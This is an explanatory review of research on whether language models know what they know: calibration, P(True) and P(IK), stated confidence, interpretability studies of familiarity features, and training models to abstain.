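A model can do well on multiple-choice questions just by comparing the options. To test whether it could also judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. The result is discouraging for abstention, which also requires a model to reject every answer it considers.

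The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. Given a mix of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): checking an answer after giving it

The true-or-false format also works on a model's own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer again and asked whether the answer was true. The probability the model gives to "True" is called P(True). They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, maths word problems and short computer programs.

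A model's own errors are harder for it to catch than random wrong options because they are answers it rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the models how to use the scale more than how to spot errors.

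Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one of them helped further. For a question about the third US president, for instance, it would see five attempts, such as "James Monroe", "Thomas Jefferson" and "John Adams". This helped significantly on tasks with short answers but less on programs and maths problems.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. It grew even though larger models make more convincing mistakes, so Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

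### P(IK): predicting success before answering

For P(True), the model judges a given answer, but for P(IK), the probability that "I know", it must predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to do this. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added an output head, a small extra component that produces one number alongside the usual token probabilities, and trained it together with the rest of the model to predict the labels.

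The results below are for the 52-billion-parameter model. The second version was trained on every kind of task in the table except the maths word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
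| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated the known from the unknown well and was very well calibrated. This carried over only partly to other tasks. On arithmetic, a model trained only on trivia discriminated very well between problems it could and couldn't solve, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training on arithmetic cut its Brier score by more than three-quarters. On predicting missing words, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

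Training on more kinds of task improved calibration, but it didn't guarantee good calibration on a new one. On maths word problems, the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident.

A model can have a high P(IK) without knowing the answer in the everyday sense. Owain Evans gave the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75. Another possibility is that P(IK) measures how hard a question is for anyone, which Kadavath and colleagues examined by comparing two models.

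Although P(IK) was trained on bare questions, it changed sensibly when the model was given extra information. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Relevant articles raised P(IK) across the trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On maths problems, P(IK) rose as the model saw more of a correct hint and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Misleading hints produced lower scores than good ones, but they partly fooled the model.

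### Confidence in words

Researchers extract P(True) and P(IK) from the model, but chatbot users need the model's confidence stated in the reply. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a statement such as "61%" or "medium confidence".

The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with GPT-3's own answers, right or wrong. The confidence label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. This was crude, since an easy multiplication like 10 × 10 would get the same low label as other two-digit multiplications, but it based the labels on the model's abilities rather than a person's. The tests then used two unfamiliar sets of questions, one on multiplication and division and the other with several right answers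 to each question, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

The table compares stated percentages with two confidence measures taken from token probabilities and with a fixed confidence chosen from the training set. The calibration error is the ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin. Lower values are better throughout.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
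|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best of the four methods on questions with several right answers, although it was too low, because GPT-3 answered a much larger share of them correctly than of the training questions. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was no better than that of always giving the same number, and its calibration was the worst of the four. The study showed that a model can learn to state its confidence, but how well this transferred depended heavily on the new task.

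Lin and colleagues also examined what GPT-3 had learned. Its stated confidence matched its token probabilities only modestly across types of question, so it wasn't simply reporting them. A simple formula based on the number of digits and the operation did worse than stated confidence, though only slightly on questions with several right answers. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on thousands, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some internal sign of its likely errors and needed only to learn how to express it. The choice of words for the confidence levels barely mattered, since five arbitrary names, from "john" to "tom", worked slightly better than "lowest" to "highest".

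### Three ways to read confidence

*CALIBER* (2026) lists the three main sources of a confidence estimate: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and stated confidence. They measure different things, so they can give different numbers for the same question.

| Source | How to read it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Take the probability of the answer's tokens, or of "True" after the answer | The answer's own probability is low if there are many ways to word it |
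| Agreement | Ask the question many times and find the share of replies with the most common meaning | A repeated error looks like certainty, and a choice of right answers looks like doubt |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a word | The figure may reflect habit or the wording of the request |

A capable model asked for a prime number below 208 might give a different one each time, so agreement and the probability of any one answer would both be low. Every answer would still be right, so a high stated confidence or a high P(True) would be correct. But agreement can be high when a model has learned something false. If it wrongly names Virgil van Dijk in 19 of 20 replies to the World Cup question, agreement is 95%.

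When models state their confidence, they follow conventions, such as rounding, that have little to do with what they know. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. People also round their confidence, and models learn from text that people wrote.

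Computing needs and access to the model often determine which measure of confidence researchers use. Measuring agreement requires several runs of the model, though Kalai and colleagues compared only two answers, the minimum. Companies often withhold token probabilities from outsiders, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, so tests of the leading models mostly rely on the confidence the models state.

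### Why pretraining produces calibrated answers

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when one letter stood for each answer. At Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether it extends to answers in the model's own words. They sampled 50 replies to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. The probability of a meaning *k* is the total probability of all the replies *z* that express it:

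$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *B* is the rule that assigns each reply to a meaning. The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If 35 of 50 replies mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, its answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

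Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for tokens, not meanings, so there is no obvious reason for this to work. To explain it, Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from the meaning it rates most likely would reduce its training loss. If there are only two possible meanings, lowering the confidence to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Long training should make such easy improvements until none is left, at which point the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reasoned similarly about their *δ*.

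The model can make this adjustment only if, before writing the first token, it has some estimate of how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve it. They have only partial proofs and experiments for the claims that pretraining finds the easy improvements and that these improvements are easy when the model has such an estimate.

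The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of reply, with models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even on SimpleQA's hard questions. The experiments also tested how easily a small add-on could learn to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Where the distribution was easy to predict, the model tended to be well calibrated, as expected from the theory.

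The 2022 finding that pretrained models are calibrated has held up and now extends to free-form answers. The 2022 work also found that calibration improved with size, but on free-form answers, models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated over meanings as the largest. Under the theory, calibration can fail where test questions differ from the training text. TruthfulQA could be such a case, because people often repeat the misconceptions it tests.

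### What post-training does to calibration

Most people use models that have been through post-training, and this often makes calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Its calibration looked very poor, but adjusting one number, the temperature *T*, largely repaired it:

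$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others. At *T* = 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, the 97% becomes 68% and each 1% becomes 11%, so the model still prefers the same option. The same temperature worked on three tests, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated their model's confidence without erasing the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature could not undo.

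OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. Its two charts of GPT-4's confidence on part of MMLU show that the model was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly less so afterwards. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

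Much of the harm to calibration comes from how reinforcement learning scores answers. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and that these rates match how often each is right on questions of this kind. If it samples its answers in these proportions, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, but if it always gives the first answer, it is right 70% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes it to give the first answer every time. Accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement among samples rises to 100%.

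Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in many post-trained models. To see which stage of training was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version was well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example answers with the same kind of loss as pretraining. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was badly calibrated. Whether post-training harms calibration therefore depends on the training objective.

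A training objective can also reward calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), for example, describes a reward for right answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that don't. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training draws on a signal the pretrained model already has.

### Does reasoning help?

Calibration over meanings depends on a model being able to predict its answer before it starts, which it can't do when it has to reason at length to find that answer. In line with the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school maths, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual chains of reasoning reached a different one. A model might reach its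 most common answer in only 60% of attempts on problems where that answer was right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models tested. A high correlation means that accuracy rises with confidence, but the confidence can still be too high overall. Models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations.

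The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. One is agreement among samples, where each chain of reasoning counts as one more draw. The other is the confidence a model states after reasoning, when it can take its working into account. *CALIBER* makes a related distinction between confidence stated before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the problem, and confidence stated afterwards, which is about whether this particular answer is right. P(IK) and P(True) differ in the same way.

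Measuring a model's confidence after it reasons doesn't always improve calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Confidence generally fell and calibration generally improved. On trivia, however, calibration barely improved, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly worse. Claude's calibration became much worse on logic problems. Reasoning can expose a mistake, but a model can also use it to justify a wrong answer.

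### Frontier models in 2026

Lin and colleagues expected pretrained models to need fine-tuning before they could state calibrated confidence. By 2026, the best chatbots could do so when asked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability for each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations, and another asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest asked about things that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day.

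A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The volunteer's Brier score was close to those of the best models, but varying confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence cut the score by a little over a quarter. The volunteer got only 70.5% right, which gives 0.208 by the same calculation, and varying confidence cut that in half. Some of that improvement took no deep self-knowledge,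 since the kiosk questions are obviously harder than the calculations.

Size still seems to help in post-trained models. Within each generation, the larger model had a better (lower) Brier score in every family tested. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. Its score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't prove that calibration itself improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, so a later release doesn't guarantee a better score.

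Kadavath and colleagues saw that P(IK) was weak on unfamiliar tasks, and stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a short quiz on reading charts and tables from images. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
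| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shared first place on the multiple-choice test, was the only model here that was badly overconfident. Good calibration in one test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, and overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others in an average. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that it was less sure of the answers it got wrong.

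Sánchez then had six leading models search through a folder of invented financial documents and state their confidence in what they found. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points when the folder also held irrelevant files, and it ranged from 38% to 71% on the questions with the most steps. The paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and some of its conclusions depend on how the grader treats borderline answers.

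## Does a model sense its own knowledge or only judge how hard a question is?

A model can be well calibrated without any sense of what it knows. Questions about obscure people are hard for every language model, for example, while nearly all of them can easily name capital cities. A model that has learned to tell hard questions from easy ones will be less confident where it is more often wrong, even if nothing inside it indicates whether it has stored the answer.

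Judging how hard a question is can predict much of whether a model will answer it correctly, because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. One model's results could therefore be used to predict another's with about 80% accuracy.

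A difficulty estimate fails on the remaining fifth, where a model's gaps are unusual. Suppose a model's pretraining text left out the 2022 World Cup. If the model judged only difficulty, it would treat the question about Wout Weghorst's goal like any other question about a famous match and confidently make up a scorer. It would also decline to give a little-known person's birthday, even if it had learned the date from an obituary.

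The same questions can test whether a model has some signal about its own knowledge. A question's general difficulty is the same for two models even when only one of them can answer it. So if each model is consistently more confident on the questions that only it can answer, its confidence must reflect something about the model itself.

### Two models with different pretraining text

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text. Model B was trained on one pass through the same collection, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then used trivia questions to train both models to predict P(IK), the chance of answering correctly, judged from the question alone. In the test set, only model A answered correctly on 650 questions, and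 only model B did on 826.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, so P(IK) measured more than general difficulty. But the difference was only about 6 percentage points, too small to help much in deciding when to abstain. Model A's average score was 46% on questions it got right and 41% on questions it got wrong.

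In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. If a model has inside information about what it knows, it should predict its own success better than the other model does. On A's record, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Averaging over the two records cancels out any general superiority of one model as a predictor, and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for models predicting their own success. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging.

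### Can another model predict the errors just as well?

*Privileged access* is philosophers' term for knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer can't obtain. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information could.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found little self-knowledge by this standard. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two large open models, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given only the question, the two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and Llama's too. In one comparison, Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. These percentages are weak evidence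 by themselves. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

When the predictor was also given the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. Checking an answer partly involves answering the question again, and a more knowledgeable model will do this better whichever model wrote the answer.

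Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. Each item contained a question, the name of the model that answered, its reply and whether the reply was right. With the same amount of data, this shared predictor beat predictors trained on a single model's record by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. It also worked well on models outside its training data, but less well on new sets of questions. They conclude that models learn to predict correctness from records of past answers, and that this skill doesn't depend on introspection.

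Ashuach and colleagues think such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. When two models succeed on the same questions, signs of one model's success also predict the other's, so a predictor based on another model looks as good as one based on the model itself. To remove this effect, they examined the questions on which the models disagreed.

Their tool was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained one probe on a model's own activity as it processed a question and others on different models' activity, all to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Their measure of self-knowledge was the difference:

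$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own activity}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best other model}}$$

The table shows this gap, averaged over each model's layers, for general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA and for problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
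| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where models disagreed, each model's own activity best predicted its success. Using a model's own activity gave no such advantage in maths. This makes sense if a maths problem's difficulty lies mostly in its structure, which any model can process, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has stored. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

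The signal is faint, however. Ashuach and colleagues also report each gap as a share of the possible improvement, so the AUROCs can be calculated. On the TriviaQA disagreements, the probes of the models' own activity scored only about 0.49 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging over layers hides some of the signal, and for Gemma the gap at the best layer was 0.081. Each model may also be unsure about the questions on which they disagree. Even so, the probes found little signal when general difficulty was no help.

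Models may still be unable to state how hard a question is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' difficulty ratings with their own results and found an AUROC of about 0.55 for most of them. The models may have an internal estimate that a probe could find but their stated ratings don't express, or they may be rating difficulty for students rather than for themselves.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

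Ashuach and colleagues found that much of their probes' success on factual questions remained when they reduced each question to its names and nouns. Part of what the probes detect therefore seems to be familiarity with the question's subject, and researchers have located this familiarity inside several models.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these numbers down into a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular city or an expression of doubt.

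Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two Gemma 2 models from Google and on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They found some features that were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature. The same features separated known from unknown entities in all four categories.

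To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers changed the features' strength and asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. It could also make the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown.

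Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before it was trained to abstain, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The unknown-entity feature also interfered with recall by reducing how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name when retrieving facts about it.

This is good evidence that pretraining produces a signal that tracks what the model can recall. It is weaker evidence against the difficulty account, because every capable model has probably learned about LeBron James and none can have learned about a film called *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other forms of self-knowledge. The model also made poor use of the signal when they asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, leaning towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

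### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how such features lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or refuse. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, mapped how those features influenced one another for a given prompt, and tested the map by changing features in the original model.

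Researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku simply continued the text, as a pretrained model would, it produced "pickleball". In its role as an assistant, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. The refusal came from "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened their activity.

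For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

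The same mechanism can cause a hallucination. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

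In the Karpathy case, the signal may well depend on what this model has learned, but it is about the person rather than the requested fact, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either account. A model that relies on this signal will be most likely to make things up about people it has learned only some facts about.

This account of Haiku is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question. The method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and it chose its examples from those successes.

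### The commit-abstain circuit

Ten newer open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, show a related pattern. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when their internal activity indicates that a question is unanswerable. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. A model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and they compared the best-scoring token that would begin an answer, *c*\*, with the best-scoring one that would begin a phrase like "I don't know", *a*\*:

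$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer question *x*, and a negative margin means it is about to abstain. The sign matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for more than a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and each MLP layer (a unit that processes each token separately). They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They classed a component as promoting answering if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting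 abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These components made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that promote answering tended to come earlier, so the models built up a preference for answering that the later components often did not reverse.

Switching off the abstention components turned 17.1% of abstentions into answers and 7.8% of answers into abstentions. Surprisingly, switching off the answering components also led mostly to more answers. It lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components, so the answering components seem to hold much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

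Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group by a factor of up to three.

| Intervention | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify answering components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each intervention reduced one kind of error and increased the other by a similar amount, as happens when a model's threshold for answering moves but it gets no better at telling which questions it can answer correctly.

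A small network trained on the separate activity of each component made the right choice about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on other components chosen at random averaged 69.4%, which suggests that the circuit holds information that the model loses when it combines everything into one decision. The gains carried over to two new sets of questions and to models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters.

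Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That is a fair description for their test questions, but some of those questions have no definite answer, and others depend on a passage that lacks the necessary information. No model could answer either kind. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can't show that the circuit detects gaps in one particular model's knowledge.

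### Does knowing what one knows require introspection?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who led the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, warns against reading too much into that model's familiarity mechanism. Lindsey notes that the part of the model that registers whether it knows an entity appears to work separately from the parts that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore answer questions about its knowledge, and usually be right, without examining its own activity.

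Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for cases that meet four conditions. The model's description of an internal state must be accurate, must change if the state changes, must not be inferred from the model's own earlier output, and must rest on an internal representation of the state itself. To test for introspection, Lindsey planted the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, inside Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey concludes that some introspective awareness exists but is highly unreliable, and notes that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the required internal representation.

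Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute even this limited claim. A model might detect only that something is unusual, without representing it as a change to its own activity. They gave four open models a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and did not alter its activity directly. The models still often reported an injection.

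Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models predicted how well their stored knowledge would hold up against a contradictory claim in the prompt, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3-70B put its own cases in the right one of three groups 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only input representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The names alone were enough to match the model's accuracy, much as a question's difficulty can be enough to predict an error.

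Evidence about other kinds of self-prediction is also divided, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to pushback. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04, or 0.24 if they could read the test items first. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its own answer was a better guide to its later behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

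Abstention doesn't require introspection in Lindsey's sense, because an accurate catalogue that covers individual facts is enough. People may not always do better, since psychology research cited by Singh and colleagues found that people's judgements about what they will remember can also rest on how familiar something feels rather than on access to the memory itself.

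## How is a model trained to say that it does not know?

Models have some internal signal of which questions they can answer, but they often answer the others anyway. Training can correct this if it is tailored to what each model knows. Developers can test the model beforehand and write example answers that match the results, or they can have it attempt each question during training and score its attempts.

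### Example answers that fit the model

In the supervised method, the developer asks the model every training question, checks its answers against a reference, and marks each question as known or unknown based on the share of correct answers. The developer then fine-tunes the model to answer the known questions and express doubt about the others.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each question once, then trained it on the true answer followed by "I am sure" if it had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it had not. The "unsure" examples still teach the model facts it lacked, but the team made only one pass through the data, and Gekhman and colleagues later found that such facts do most of their harm after many passes.

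Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with average precision, which is highest when a model is more confident of all its right answers than of any wrong one. On the MMLU exam questions, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU subjects left out of the training data, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. But on new topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

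A single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows something, since a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B's chat version and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They then trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own right answers, and all others with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of the test questions. The 70B version did 5.8 points better than the 7B version after the same fine-tuning.

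The fine-tuned model also declined some questions it could answer correctly. Cheng and colleagues reduced this over-abstention with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The pairs ranked a correct answer above a refusal when the model could answer the question, and a refusal above a wrong answer when it could not. Ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model what to say, while these pairs also mark unnecessary refusals as mistakes.

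Meta used a similar procedure for its widely used Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that developers took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled its answers. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training target. The paper states that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Because the questions came from the pretraining data, they tested whether the model could recall facts it had already been trained on.

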